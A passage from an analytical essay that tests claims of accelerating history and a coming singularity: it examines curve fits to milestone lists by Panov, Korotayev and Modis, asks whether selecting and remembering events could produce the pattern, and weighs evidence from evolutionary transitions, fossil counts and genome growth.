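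A fixed doubling time of ten years cannot fit the past. The rate of milestones would have doubled twenty times between 1805 and 2005, making it about a million times higher. If milestones came every 20 years in 2005, they would have come every 20 million years in 1805.

### Panov's fit

Panov estimated α and t* from the dates of his biospheric revolutions by plotting the time left until t* on a logarithmic scale against each revolution's number in the sequence. His rule is a straight line on such a graph, and the slope gives α. The best fit had α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. He remarks that α is close to e, the base of natural logarithms (2.718), but draws no conclusion from this. Snooks had earlier proposed a factor of 3 for the growth of biomass, and the physicist Sergey Kapitza one of 2.5 to 3 for human evolution.

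Over nine powers of ten, points can look close to a straight line even when individual dates are well off it. Panov writes that one may safely move each date by up to 30 percent, and such a shift is hardly visible on his graph. Some dates miss the line by more than that. With t* at 2004, the best line through his points puts the beginning of farming roughly 20,000 years ago, while his list puts it 9,000 to 12,000 years ago.

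Panov describes the rule as phenomenological, meaning that it summarises the dates without explaining them, and he warns against using it for serious extrapolation into the far future or the very distant past. He still extends it one step backwards, as a hypothesis. The first interval on his list, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, lasted 2.5 billion years. The interval before it, in which chemistry produced the first living things, should have lasted 2.67 times as long, or 6.7 billion years. Extending the fitted line directly gives 5.5 billion years.

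The Earth is far too young for either, since by Panov's account at most 200 million years were available here for this chemistry. He suggests that most of it took place on older planets and that life came to Earth through space. If so, life everywhere in the Galaxy should share the same chemical base and molecular handedness, a prediction that can be tested. The mismatch could just as well mean that the rule does not apply before the first cells. So far, this is the only extrapolation of the curve beyond the data that can be compared with known dates, and it needs an additional hypothesis to fit them.

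### Korotayev's fits

Korotayev took the 27 milestones of the Modis list that Kurzweil had reproduced and converted the intervals between them into milestone rates. He then looked for the date t* for which a power of the time left until t* best described the rates. The result was 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003. The exponent was free to take any value, and it came out so close to 1 that he dropped it, leaving 2.054/(2029 − t). The fit has an R² of 0.999, which means that the curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates on a logarithmic scale.

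The formula makes each interval slightly less than half of the time left until 2029, the singularity date. That is about a century around 1829, about a millennium 2,000 years before the singularity date, and about a billion years two billion years before it. For 21 of the 26 intervals on the list, the actual length differs from the calculated one by no more than about a quarter. The largest miss is the interval from the first stone tools to *Homo sapiens*, which is 1.6 million years on the list and 1.1 million by the formula. Some intervals match almost exactly, such as the one from the Industrial Revolution to modern physics, which is 125 years on the list and 124 by the formula.

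Korotayev also fitted an exponential curve in calendar time to the same rates, but its R² was only 0.28. To follow the slow early part of the record, this curve has to rise so gently that even today it implies only one milestone about every 140,000 years. This rules out constant yearly growth over ten billion years, but not a curve that follows the hyperbola for most of history and then levels off.

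For Panov's list, Korotayev obtained almost the same formula, 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with an R² of 0.9991. He dropped the exponent here too, which matters a little more than in the first case because it raises the calculated rate a billion years before t* by nearly a quarter. He had expected the two equations to be similar but was astonished by how similar they were. The agreement in the exponent is probably more impressive, since nothing in the method makes it come out near 1, although the way authors choose their milestones might.

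The singularity dates agree less closely than the two-year gap suggests. Slides by Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, give another result from Panov's method, applied to human history alone.

| Data | What the author fitted | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's list, whole | Dates against revolution number | 2004 |
| Panov's series, from the Middle Palaeolithic | Dates against revolution number | 2064 |
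| Panov's list, whole | Rates against time left | 2027 |
| Modis's list, 27 milestones | Rates against time left | 2029 |

One series gives singularity dates 60 years apart, depending on the method and on how much of the past the author includes. As in the worked example, the old milestones have almost no effect on t*, because a 60-year shift changes the time between t* and a milestone 100,000 years ago by only 0.06 percent. A handful of recent events therefore determine the date in the 2020s, although the data span four billion years. Korotayev cautions against taking the near-identical singularity dates of different series too seriously and attributes much of the agreement to coincidence.

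### Modis's bell-shaped curve

Modis starts from the same shrinking intervals but fits a curve that turns down. His latest version has five steps.

1. He takes the 13 intervals between his 14 milestones.
2. He divides the importance of each milestone, equal for all by assumption, by its interval to get the complexity it added. If the importance is 1, fire added 1/400,000, or 0.0000025 units, and the Internet 1/28, or 0.036. AI has no value yet, because its interval will end only with the next milestone.
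3. He plots these values against milestone number, from 1 to 13.
4. He fits the derivative of a logistic curve, which is a symmetrical bell: Mα/[(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]. Here x is the milestone number, x₀ the number at which the bell peaks, M the total complexity that all milestones will ever add, and α the steepness. (This α is a different constant from Panov's.)
5. He reads off the peak. The best fit has α = 0.81, M = 0.18 and x₀ = 13.71, so complexity is added fastest between the Internet, at 13, and AI, at 14.

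Modis reports an R² of 0.980 and writes that the curve aligns closely with all the data points. His first eight values are all below 3 percent of the peak height, so on a linear scale any curve that stays near zero until the Renaissance would match them. The other five values determine the result. One of them, from the 46 years after modern physics, is 0.022, and the fitted curve is roughly a third lower at that point.

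Modis offers two reasons to expect a bell curve. In his 2002 study, he argued that complexity breeds more complexity, but that a system with too many connections loses its ability to adapt, so the growth must eventually reach a limit. Later he added an analogy with entropy, roughly the disorder of a system. A cup of coffee is easy to describe when cream rests on top and when the two have mixed completely. In between, while the disorder is still increasing, the cream forms swirls that are hard to describe. If entropy follows an S-curve and complexity is its rate of change, complexity should rise and then fall. Modis admits that this relation does not hold rigorously in all cases.

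The analogy does not quite match the graph. A rate of change of entropy is a change per unit of time, whereas Modis fits a change per milestone. The vertical axis shows the complexity that each milestone adds, and every value on the fitted curve is positive, so the running total never falls. In 2002, Modis described the peak as the moment when complexity grew fastest. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the same kind of peak the maximum of complexity itself, after which it declines. This requires treating the running total as entropy instead of complexity. The curve alone supports only the first description, in which complexity keeps growing after the peak, but more slowly.

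### What milestone number does to the graph

Modis puts milestone number on the horizontal axis because the events are so crowded towards the present that no logistic curve in calendar time can fit them. The 400,000 years after the taming of fire then take up as much room as the 28 years after the Internet. Geometric shrinkage of the intervals appears as ordinary exponential growth, and the singularity date is no longer on the graph because it would lie at an infinite milestone number.

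A milestone's number also depends on how many earlier milestones are on the list. If Modis had listed the transistor separately, the Internet would be milestone 14 and AI milestone 15. An extra entry therefore moves every later point to the right on this axis, whereas on a calendar axis the later points would stay where they are.

In calendar time, Modis's curve is closely related to his rivals'. Far below its peak, his bell curve is nearly an exponential that rises by a factor of 2.25 per milestone. The intervals therefore shrink by a factor of 2.25 at each step, as in Panov's rule but with a slightly smaller constant, and the milestone rate follows a hyperbola. Near the peak, the bell curve levels off, whereas the hyperbola would rise to infinity. So the choice between the hyperbolic and the logistic curve depends only on the last few centuries, and the 0.999 that Korotayev obtained for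 the whole record does not show which is right.

### How few points lie near the turn

For each milestone, the table compares Modis's fitted bell curve with the pure exponential in milestone number that the bell curve follows in its early part.

| Milestone | Bell below the exponential by |
|---|---|
| 8. Zero and decimals | 2% |
| 9. Renaissance | 4% |
| 10. Industrial Revolution | 9% |
| 11. Modern physics | 19% |
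| 12. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 36% |
| 13. Internet | 59% |

For the first eight milestones, the gap between the curves is at most 2 percent, far smaller than the uncertainty in dates such as that of the first burials, so better archaeology could hardly help to choose between them. The curves differ by more than a factor of two only at the Internet, and differences in the milestones' importance could explain that by themselves. An exponential fitted separately to all 13 points would be even closer, because its slope could be adjusted.

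Modis agrees that the early data contribute little. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that the trend is purely exponential up to the Renaissance and that the six most recent milestones strongly influence the forecasts. He regards this as an advantage, since people are unlikely to have forgotten a major event of the last 500 years. But six milestones give only five intervals for fitting a curve with three adjustable constants.

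Both fits have data only for the rising side of the bell curve, and Modis inferred the falling side from the curve's symmetry. In the recent fit, the last value belongs to milestone 13 and the peak is at 13.71. In the 2002 fit, the last value belonged to milestone 27 and the peak was at 27.89.

The evidence for a turn is therefore that the last few intervals shrink slightly more slowly. On the 2026 list, intervals shrink by an average factor of 2.2 from one to the next, but the last three are 46, 46 and 28 years, which gives factors of only 1.0 and 1.6. The shrinking also slowed much earlier in the list. The interval after agriculture is 1.6 times as long as the one after writing, and the interval after classical thought is only 1.2 times as long as the next. In both cases the intervals soon began to shrink quickly again.

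In 2002, Modis compared the two curves with a chi-square test, which divides each data point's distance from the curve by its estimated error, squares the results and adds them up. A good fit should give a total close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of data points minus the number of adjustable constants. The total was 28.3 for the exponential, with 25 degrees of freedom, and 20.2 for the logistic, with 24. Modis translates these into confidence levels of 30 and 70 percent, and neither curve fails the test.

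A direct comparison favors the logistic more than those two percentages suggest. The exponential is a limiting case of the logistic, which has one more constant. Adding that constant lowered the score by 8.1, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times if the estimated errors were right. But the curves differ mainly at the recent end, where Modis had to use error estimates from older milestones. He also warns that the test leaves out disagreements over dates and differences in the milestones' importance. With larger errors for the recent points, much of the logistic's advantage could disappear.

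He tried the same method on Coren's 13 critical transitions and got an excellent logistic fit, with its midpoint around 1860 instead of 1990. He calls the agreement exceptionally good for such a coarse list, but concedes that it must be a coincidence. The 130-year difference is tiny on a scale of billions of years, but it is large for judging whether innovation has already begun to slow, because a peak in 1860 would mean that electricity, flight, nuclear energy and the computer all came after the slowdown began.

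Modis's 2002 paper also contains a different explanation for the recent easing. In the canonical list he saw stretches of rapid crowding alternating with stretches of nearly even spacing. He drew seven small S-curves through them by eye, because each stretch had too few points for a proper fit. The seventh, "Scientific", begins with the Renaissance, is steepest around the steam engine and levels off with modern physics. Each of the six earlier plateaus gave way to another steep rise. The even spacing of the twentieth century could therefore be the top of the large bell curve, as Modis believes, or a seventh plateau, and the intervals known so far are compatible with both.

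## Whether choosing and remembering events produces the pattern

These fits all take the milestone dates as given. But authors chose those dates from far more events than anyone could list, and they know more about recent centuries than about the time when the first fish appeared. If their choices or memories favour the recent past in a regular way, the dates could fit a hyperbola whatever the true pace of innovation was.

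### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

In *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, de Vries imagines a list maker who wants to cover a very long period but also include some recent events, so that readers can relate the list to their own lives. To fit both on one line, the list maker uses a logarithmic scale and spreads events evenly along it, which makes the intervals between events shorter toward the present.

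1. Let T be the age of one event and T′ the age of the next older one. Even spacing means that log T′ − log T is the same for every pair of neighbours.
2. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so T′/T is also the same for every pair. Call this ratio r.
3. The interval between the two events is T′ − T, which equals (1 − 1/r) × T′. It is a fixed share of the older event's age.

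If r is 2, for example, the events might fall 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The intervals between them are then 400, 200 and 100 years. Each interval is half the age of the older event, so they form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The derivation does not depend on what happened in history.

De Vries thinks that someone living in 1600 would have named as many world-changing events in the previous century as people now name for the twentieth. A modern list maker reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but insists on listing radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors, the Internet and the human genome. This is plausible, but de Vries infers the habit from how often scientists use logarithmic scales and did not survey any list makers.

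Modis's widening time bins, which he uses again in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, build in something close to this habit. Suppose that events came at a constant rate, that each bin was twice as wide as the next more recent one, and that each bin gave one milestone at the average date of its events. A bin from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago would give a milestone 1,500 years ago, and the next two bins would give milestones 750 and 375 years ago, so the intervals would halve each time. The bins would therefore produce an accelerating pattern even from evenly spaced events. They are not the only source of Modis's pattern, though, because his clusters are less regular than this and his entries were already crowded towards the present before he sorted them.

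### A constant rate that looks like acceleration

Suppose people had made exactly one innovation every ten years for the past million years, 100,000 in all, and that all were equally important. A historian today lists three from each tenfold stretch of the past, plus the most recent one.

| Years ago | Innovations that occurred | Innovations kept | Average interval on the list (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
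| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 3 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 9,000 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 900 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 | 3 | 300 |
| 10 to 100 | 9 | 3 | 30 |

If the historian picks innovations from 1,000,000, 500,000 and 200,000 years ago, then from 100,000, 50,000 and 20,000, and so on down to 10 years ago, the list has sixteen milestones. The intervals between them shrink from 500,000 years to 10, even though an innovation occurred every ten years throughout. A historian who kept every thousandth innovation would find milestones 10,000 years apart, with no acceleration.

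Korotayev's procedure cannot distinguish this list from the real ones. Fitting a power of the time before present to the fifteen milestone rates gives 1.89 divided by that time, with an exponent of 1.000 and an R² of 0.9993. Korotayev's figures for Panov's list are almost identical. The constants match by chance, because the constant depends on how many events the historian keeps from each stretch. The exponent and the R² would be about the same with two events per stretch or five.

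The historian could also have written the same list if the true rate had risen or fallen over the million years, as long as each stretch contained enough innovations to choose from.

This does not show that innovation was constant. The last interval on Modis's longer list is 45 years, and at that rate there would have been nearly 90 million milestones since the first cells. Biologists are unlikely to have overlooked so many changes as important as the Internet, even though such comparisons are vague. Selection probably makes a real acceleration look straighter and steeper rather than creating all of it.

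### The value of a high R²

An R² of 0.999 is less impressive here than it would be for two separately measured quantities, because both axes use the same dates. One axis gives the age of each event, and the other gives the time between that event and the next. Biologists face a related artefact when they compare rates of evolution measured over different lengths of time.

This shared origin limits where the points can fall. No interval can be longer than the time from its start to the zero year, so every point lies on one side of a diagonal. A point can lie far from that diagonal only if two milestones are very close together for their age, such as two events 400 million years ago that are 10,000 years apart. Authors merge such events into one milestone, which keeps the points near the diagonal.

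The enormous range of the dates accounts for the rest of the high R². R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the data, so a large enough spread makes even wide scatter look negligible. If every interval were wrong by a factor of two, half too long and half too short, R² would still be about 0.99 for milestones spread evenly over nine powers of ten. Over a single power of ten, the same errors would reduce it to roughly 0.5.

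Even dates placed at random on a logarithmic time scale, with an average of three per tenfold stretch over nine powers of ten, give an R² of about 0.97. Twenty-seven dates placed at random on a linear scale of four billion years would instead lie about 150 million years apart on average, with no trend. The high R² therefore confirms that the milestones are spread across all scales of time, which was already plain from the list, but we cannot tell from it whether the spread comes from history or from the author's choice of events.

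The figure also depends on the scale. De Vries fitted a straight line to Modis's data on ordinary axes and got an R² of only 0.7, while Korotayev got 0.999 from much the same milestones. De Vries's in-house statistician, S., considers values below 0.8 poor and values below 0.5 laughable. On ordinary axes, the few intervals of hundreds of millions or billions of years determine the fit, whereas on logarithmic axes an interval of 50 years counts as much as one of 500 million.

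The choice of t* improves the fit further, since Korotayev took 2029 from the best-fitting equation instead of fixing it in advance.

### Memory and the historian of 1525

Schmidhuber suggests that human memory may already arrange the past the way De Vries's list maker chooses to lay it out. Under his rule, a person or a society divides the past into periods, each a fixed number of times longer than the more recent one next to it, and gives every period the same amount of memory. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much room as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. The longer period is compressed to fit, and only a few important memories of it survive.

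The rule is relevant to his own list because he counts a development as essential if history books give it a major chapter. If historians divide their chapters as the memory rule implies, each chapter covers about twice as many years as the one after it. The intervals in a list of chapter subjects then halve, as they do in his list.

To show how the trap could work in another age, Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had come to Europe around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. The historian would expect the intervals to keep halving, to 12, 6 and 3 years, so that history would converge around 1540. The historian would also have had in mind other events that seemed important then but that people have mostly forgotten.

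Schmidhuber invented the example and chose its three dates knowing the result he wanted. If printing is dated to 1450, as is more usual, and the Reformation to 1517, the intervals are 42 and 25 years and the convergence moves to about 1554. A real chronicle might have looked different. But the example shows how easy it is to find a convergence just ahead, and Schmidhuber thinks this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing the end.

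He also mentions a second kind of memory decay, in which all events older than n units of time share an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. This would produce a different list, although he calls the two kinds similar. Doubling the age would halve the number of older events still remembered, so milestones might fall at 12,000, 6,000, 4,000 and 3,000 years ago, for example. The interval between them would grow with the square of the time before present. Kurzweil's line would be twice as steep, and the exponent in Korotayev's formula would be close to 2 instead of 1. So if memory decay produced the pattern, it must have been the first kind, which gives equal space to each doubling of age.

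### Modis answers his own doubt

Modis conceded that fading memory could be enough to explain his milestones. The concession began when someone told him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet. In a 2012 passage that he reprints in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the Internet was. He kept the passage in his chapter over the editor's vehement objections.

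His forecasts depend mostly on the short period since the Renaissance, and he gives two other reasons for not worrying too much. If one selects only the few most important milestones, they should remain important over time. He also thinks recent milestones are unlikely to have gone unrecognised, because people saw the importance of the Internet and AI immediately, and of nuclear energy even before it arrived.

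This is a fair answer to the objection about forgetting, since historians have not lost track of anything comparable to the steam engine since 1500. But a short window does not prevent the opposite mistake of overrating what is new, as in the remark about Facebook. De Vries's habit works just as well over five centuries, with milestones 500, 200, 100 and 50 years ago, as it does over four billion years. The short window may protect the forecast of a turning point, but Modis cannot use it to defend the regular pattern over the preceding 699,500 years, where forgetting would have had most of its effect.

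His confidence that people recognise milestones immediately is also open to doubt. In *2006*, a survey of the history of AI, Schmidhuber (2006) writes that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. Schmidhuber's own entry for the year 2000 lists a mathematical theory of universal AI, a subject he has contributed to, alongside personal computers and the Web, and he asks whether people will later consider it a milestone. Kelly goes further in *The Technium* and argues that a society can see a change of this kind only after going through it.

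### The Weber–Fechner law

These explanations rest on a psychological idea much older than the milestone lists. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the starting amount. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 can just tell 1,000 grams from about 1,020. Fechner concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If people judge historical distance this way, the gap between 10 and 20 years ago seems as large as the gap between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago. A list that feels evenly spaced will then satisfy de Vries's assumption.

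Some evidence suggests that people perceive time this way. Kosheleva and Kreinovich (2025), in *Space-Time Perception*, report that empirical studies of subjective time fit a power law reasonably well and a logarithm even better. Only the logarithm gives the right exponent for the milestone lists. If felt distance grew with the square root of time, which is one possible power law, events 100, 400, 900 and 1,600 years ago would seem evenly spaced, but their intervals of 700, 500 and 300 years shrink much too slowly to match the lists. Applying the logarithmic law to geological time, which nobody has experienced, assumes that people treat dates they have read about as they treat time they have lived through.

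In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) grants that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce series with a hyperbolic shape, but concludes that the pattern in the lists of Panov, Modis and Kurzweil comes "first of all" from real hyperbolic acceleration. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book containing that chapter, Harper (2020) says that Korotayev clearly shows the hyperbolic pattern to be real. Harper also reports that Snooks, who wrote another chapter, disagrees and considers the true long-term trend exponential.

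In slides on the same subject, Korotayev supports his view with world population. Until the early 1970s, population followed nearly the same formula as the milestone rate, a constant divided by 2027 − t, and the correlation between the two is 0.997. Korotayev concludes that the match is not a coincidence, drawing on the economist Michael Kremer's argument that if each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population will produce proportionally more inventions.

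The population figures have the advantage that demographers did not derive them from lists of milestones, but the correlation is weak evidence. Suppose the historian with one innovation every ten years is writing in 2010. Five of the listed intervals start between 1010 and 1960, and they last 500, 300, 100, 50 and 30 years. The correlation between their milestone rates and Korotayev's population formula is 0.999, slightly higher than the one he reports, even though population has no effect on innovation in this imaginary world. Any list with even logarithmic spacing written around 2000 would pass this test, because population happened to be rising steeply at about the same time.

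Korotayev offers two further pieces of evidence, which have similar weaknesses. The first is a calculation by Fomin, following Kapitza, that population grew by about the same factor, 2.8, from each of Panov's revolutions to the next. This restates the earlier result. If population is inversely proportional to the time left until 2027, and the time left at each milestone is 1/2.67 of the time left at the previous one, population must grow by a factor of 2.67 between them. The second is a separate series of purely technological turning points, which has a correlation of 0.992 with population. This series is also a list of major transitions, chosen by a team that included Korotayev, so the same selection effect could have shaped it.

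Kremer's argument is better evidence than the correlations. If more people have more ideas, innovation must have sped up as population grew, however badly anyone chose the milestones. De Vries would not object, since he suspected that population growth was still the main driver in the historical period, with some bias on top. He did not test this and doubted that such sparse and arbitrary data would make a test worthwhile. For human history, the two men differ mainly over how much the bias adds. Kremer's argument does not apply to milestones that predate humans.

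### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

In Washington Monthly in 2005, Drum agreed with Kurzweil's forecast and thought he was right about the trends in hardware and software, but complained that Kurzweil's milestone chart "cheats" by stopping early. When Drum extended the line, it implied that the singularity should have been imminent instead of forty years away.

Drum extended the line only to the previous month, which was a fair test because "one month ago" has a place on a logarithmic axis. The extended line implied that major inventions were arriving weekly in 2005, and they were not. Kurzweil objected that such an axis cannot run into the future, which is true, but Drum's extension stayed in the past.

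Drum's objection applies more to the choice of zero year than to the hyperbola. Kurzweil's axis counts back from the present, so the expected interval between events approaches zero on whatever day the chart is read. Korotayev's formula counts down to 2029 and gives an interval of nearly twelve years for 2005, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Kelly used Drum's extended chart to argue that the singularity is always near. In The Technium, he imagines Benjamin Franklin making a chart in 1800, and he concludes that the whole idea of a singularity is meaningless.

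He mistakenly writes that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a log-log graph, but exponential growth over time is straight only on a semi-log graph, which keeps the time axis linear. A straight line on a log-log graph indicates a power law, such as a hyperbola.

Exponential growth has no special date, and on ordinary axes it seems to shoot upwards wherever the graph ends. Philip Winston illustrated this effect in drawings that Kelly added to his essay. When the curve is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical part appears. A true hyperbola, however, has a fixed singularity date. With accurate data and a good fit, Franklin would have found a date in the twenty-first century, not 1800. Kelly's claim therefore holds for exponential growth and for any chart whose zero year is fixed at the present, but not for truly hyperbolic growth.

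Kurzweil insisted in his reply to Kelly that the chart shows only past acceleration. He thus gave up the forecast from it but kept the claim about the past, which a selection effect undermines. De Vries had published his derivation three months earlier, but Kurzweil did not discuss there how authors choose the events.

The chart he recommended for forecasts plots how long communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. De Vries's algebra does not apply to it because the chart does not use the gaps between neighbouring entries. But someone still has to choose the technologies, and a recent one that spreads slowly cannot appear until it has reached mass use. This omission makes the latest adoption times look shorter than they are.

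### Tests that could separate bias from fact

Lists of major events written in earlier centuries would provide a direct test, because the people who wrote them could not share today's viewpoint, which Schmidhuber suspects biased Kurzweil's historians. If selection produces the pattern, the singularity date from a list written in 1600 should fall soon after 1600, and the date from one written in 1800 soon after 1800. If innovation really followed Korotayev's hyperbola, both dates should fall in the 2020s, with an error of a century or more.

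Counting milestones would be easier than fitting a curve to them. By Korotayev's formula, the twentieth century should contain about seven times as many milestones as the sixteenth. De Vries expects an author in 1600 to have listed as many for the previous hundred years as a modern author lists for the last hundred. The test needs lists written at the time, not modern lists cut off at 1600, because a modern author has already left out many sixteenth-century events. Henry Adams comes close to an early case, since in 1904 he also saw history speeding up towards his own day, but he relied on coal output rather than a list of milestones.

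Recent lists allow a small version of the test. After the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995, Korotayev's formula predicts the next milestone in about 2012. Modis now puts it in 2023, with AI. Fitting this 28-year interval to the same formula requires moving the singularity date from 2029 to about 2052. Kelly and de Vries would expect the date to move later as the observer moves forward in time. However, one interval is very little evidence, and a real slowdown, which Modis and Korotayev predict, would have the same effect.

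Fixed criteria would test how events were chosen rather than when they were chosen. Researchers would define a milestone before looking at any dates, then include everything that qualified. People who did not know the purpose could do the sorting. The criteria must not favour the present. They could require use by a tenth of all people alive, for example, but not by a hundred million people, because that would exclude everything before the world had that many inhabitants. Modis's rule of two mentions does not solve the problem, because the authors he counts may all share the same bias. Even a perfect rule could not recover innovations that left no trace, so the oldest periods would still look emptier than they were.

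| Test | If selection makes the pattern | If innovation followed the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Lists written in 1600 or 1800 | Singularity date soon after each list was written | Singularity date in the 2020s, with a wide error |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Intervals shrink much less or not at all | Intervals shrink as before |
| Measures without a list | No particular trend expected | Growth speeds up here as well |

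Measures such as world population, energy use and the number of species in the fossil record avoid the problem of choosing events. Researchers estimate them at set dates, and the estimates can rise, fall or stay level without anyone deciding which events were important. The estimates have their own errors, especially for the distant past, and each measure covers only one aspect of change. A steady trend in these measures would not rule out acceleration in something else, but a clear rise in the growth rate would be evidence of acceleration that choosing or remembering events could not have produced.

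## Whether the evolution of life has sped up

Biologists have their own lists, counts and measured rates, and compiled most of them for purposes other than showing that history accelerates. These records are also biased, but in different ways from a list of milestones.

### Major transitions and megatrajectories

In 1995, the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, focusing on changes in how living things store and transmit information. They noticed that after many of these changes, units that had once reproduced on their own could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, for instance, descend from free-living bacteria. In 2000, the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach divided the history of life into six "megatrajectories", each of which depended on the one before and opened new ways of living.

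The table gives rounded dates for both lists. Most are minimum ages, since an innovation must be at least as old as its oldest known fossil.

| List | Step | Years ago | Interval to the next step (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major transitions | Enclosed molecules, chromosomes, genetic code (three steps) | Over 3.5 billion | About 1.9 billion |
| | Cells with nuclei (eukaryotes) | 1.65 billion | 600 million |
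| | Sexual reproduction | 1.05 billion | 250 million |
| | Animals, plants and fungi | 800 million | 650 million |
| | Colonies with sterile castes, such as termites | 150 million | About 150 million |
| | Human language | Disputed | |
| Megatrajectories | Origin of life, spread of bacteria (two steps) | Over 3.5 billion | About 1.9 billion |
| | Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.65 billion | 850 million |
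| | Multicellular organisms | 800 million | 330 million |
| | Life on land | 470 million | 467 million |
| | Intelligence and technology | 3 million | |

On both lists, the intervals are shorter at the end than at the beginning, but they don't shrink steadily. The interval after the first animals, plants and fungi is more than twice as long as the one before it. Life also took longer to get from land plants to stone tools than from multicellularity to land. With so few intervals, revising a single date can change the pattern. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually. If sex arose together with the nucleus, the intervals of 600 and 250 million years become one of 850 million.

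The earliest transitions fit the idea of acceleration worst. The first probable chemical traces of life date from 200 to 800 million years after the Earth became habitable. If cells with chromosomes and a genetic code left those traces, three transitions happened in that time, and the fourth came some two billion years later. Korotayev's formula, in which each interval is just under half of the time left, allows only one milestone that early.

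Geologists call the period from about 1.8 to 0.8 billion years ago the "boring billion". Eukaryotes and some simple multicellular forms appear in the fossil record during it, but Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, describes their diversification as slow, with the complex animals, fungi and algae diverging only around 800 million years ago. An almost eventless billion years fits the hyperbola, which predicts a gap of nearly 900 million years after a milestone 1.8 billion years ago, even though so long a lull looks like a serious problem for acceleration.

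Biologists have since revised the 1995 list because its entries did not all meet one definition. A newer version by the biologist Matthew Herron keeps only transitions that produce a new kind of evolving individual. It excludes language because people who talk to each other still reproduce separately. Without language, the latest new kind of transition on the original list is about 150 million years old. Several of the others happened repeatedly, and multicellularity evolved many times, so the count also depends on whether one includes every occurrence or only the first. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to treat the major transitions as steps towards human intelligence.

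### Counting fossil genera

Fossil counts can measure the diversity of life without anyone having to decide which innovations were important. The American palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski recorded the first and last known appearances of about 36,000 genera (groups of closely related species) of marine animals. Diversity at a given date can be measured by counting the genera whose ranges include that date. By this measure, diversity rose quickly in the Cambrian and Ordovician periods and then stayed roughly level for about 200 million years. It collapsed in the mass extinction 252 million years ago, recovered, and climbed to its highest values near the present.

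Sepkoski explained this history with a logistic model of three successive groups of animals. Each group followed its own S-curve, and the later groups grew more slowly but had higher ceilings. In 2007, Korotayev and the palaeontologist Alexander Markov instead fitted one hyperbola to the whole record and reported that it matched the genus counts much better than an exponential or a logistic curve. They attributed the shape to feedback between the number of genera and the complexity of their communities.

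A single logistic curve is a weak alternative to compare with the hyperbola, though, because Sepkoski needed three. The hyperbola also fails to reproduce the long plateau and the greatest extinction on record, the two features his model was meant to explain.

Even if diversity did grow hyperbolically, its curve differs from the one Korotayev found in the milestones. On a hyperbola, the time left until the singularity date shrinks by the same factor as the quantity grows. If diversity rose tenfold over the last 500 million years, the time left must have shrunk to a tenth, so the singularity would be about 55 million years away. For it to be 20 years away, diversity would have had to rise 25-million-fold. The fossil counts may therefore show accelerating growth, but on a much longer timescale than the milestone lists.

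The rise towards the present may also be partly an artefact known as the pull of the Recent. Suppose two genera each left a single fossil 60 million years ago, and one of them is still alive. The living genus counts as present throughout the last 60 million years, although nobody has found it in younger rocks. The extinct one counts only at the date of its fossil, even if it survived for another 40 million years. Because zoologists know living animals far better than fossil ones, this rule adds genera mainly to recent periods. Younger rocks also inflate the recent counts because more of them survive at the surface and their fossils are often better preserved.

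The first of these effects was small for at least one large group, the bivalves, which include clams and mussels. In 2003, David Jablonski and colleagues found that about 95 percent of living bivalve genera with a fossil record also had fossils from the last few million years, so their ranges extended that far even without counting the living animals. Uneven sampling seems to matter more. In 2008, John Alroy and colleagues compared equal samples from each period and found that marine invertebrate diversity in the last 23 million years was less than twice its level in the middle of the Palaeozoic era, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous. Such a small rise over nearly 400 million years gives little support to the idea of hyperbolic growth.

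### Genomes that double at a steady rate

In 2013, the biologists Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon used genomes to measure complexity. For each of five groups (bacteria and similar cells, eukaryotes, worms, fish and mammals), they estimated the length of DNA that has a function and does not repeat other DNA. They plotted each estimate on a logarithmic scale against the date when the group arose. The points lie close to a straight line, with complexity doubling roughly every 350 million years.

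A straight line on such a graph means exponential growth, so the result contradicts the hyperbola even though both sides describe acceleration. If each doubling counted as a milestone, the interval between milestones would stay at 350 million years from the first cells to the first mammals. Korotayev's formula instead makes the milestone rate 28 times higher 125 million years ago than 3.5 billion years ago.

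The measurement has several weaknesses. The line is fitted to only five points, each chosen to represent the most complex group of its time. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as mammals and still have small genomes. The genome sizes come from living species, which may differ greatly from the first members of their groups. Biologists also disagree about how much mammalian DNA has a function, with estimates ranging from less than a tenth to most of it. A tenfold error in that share would equal more than three doublings, or over a billion years of growth at the fitted rate.

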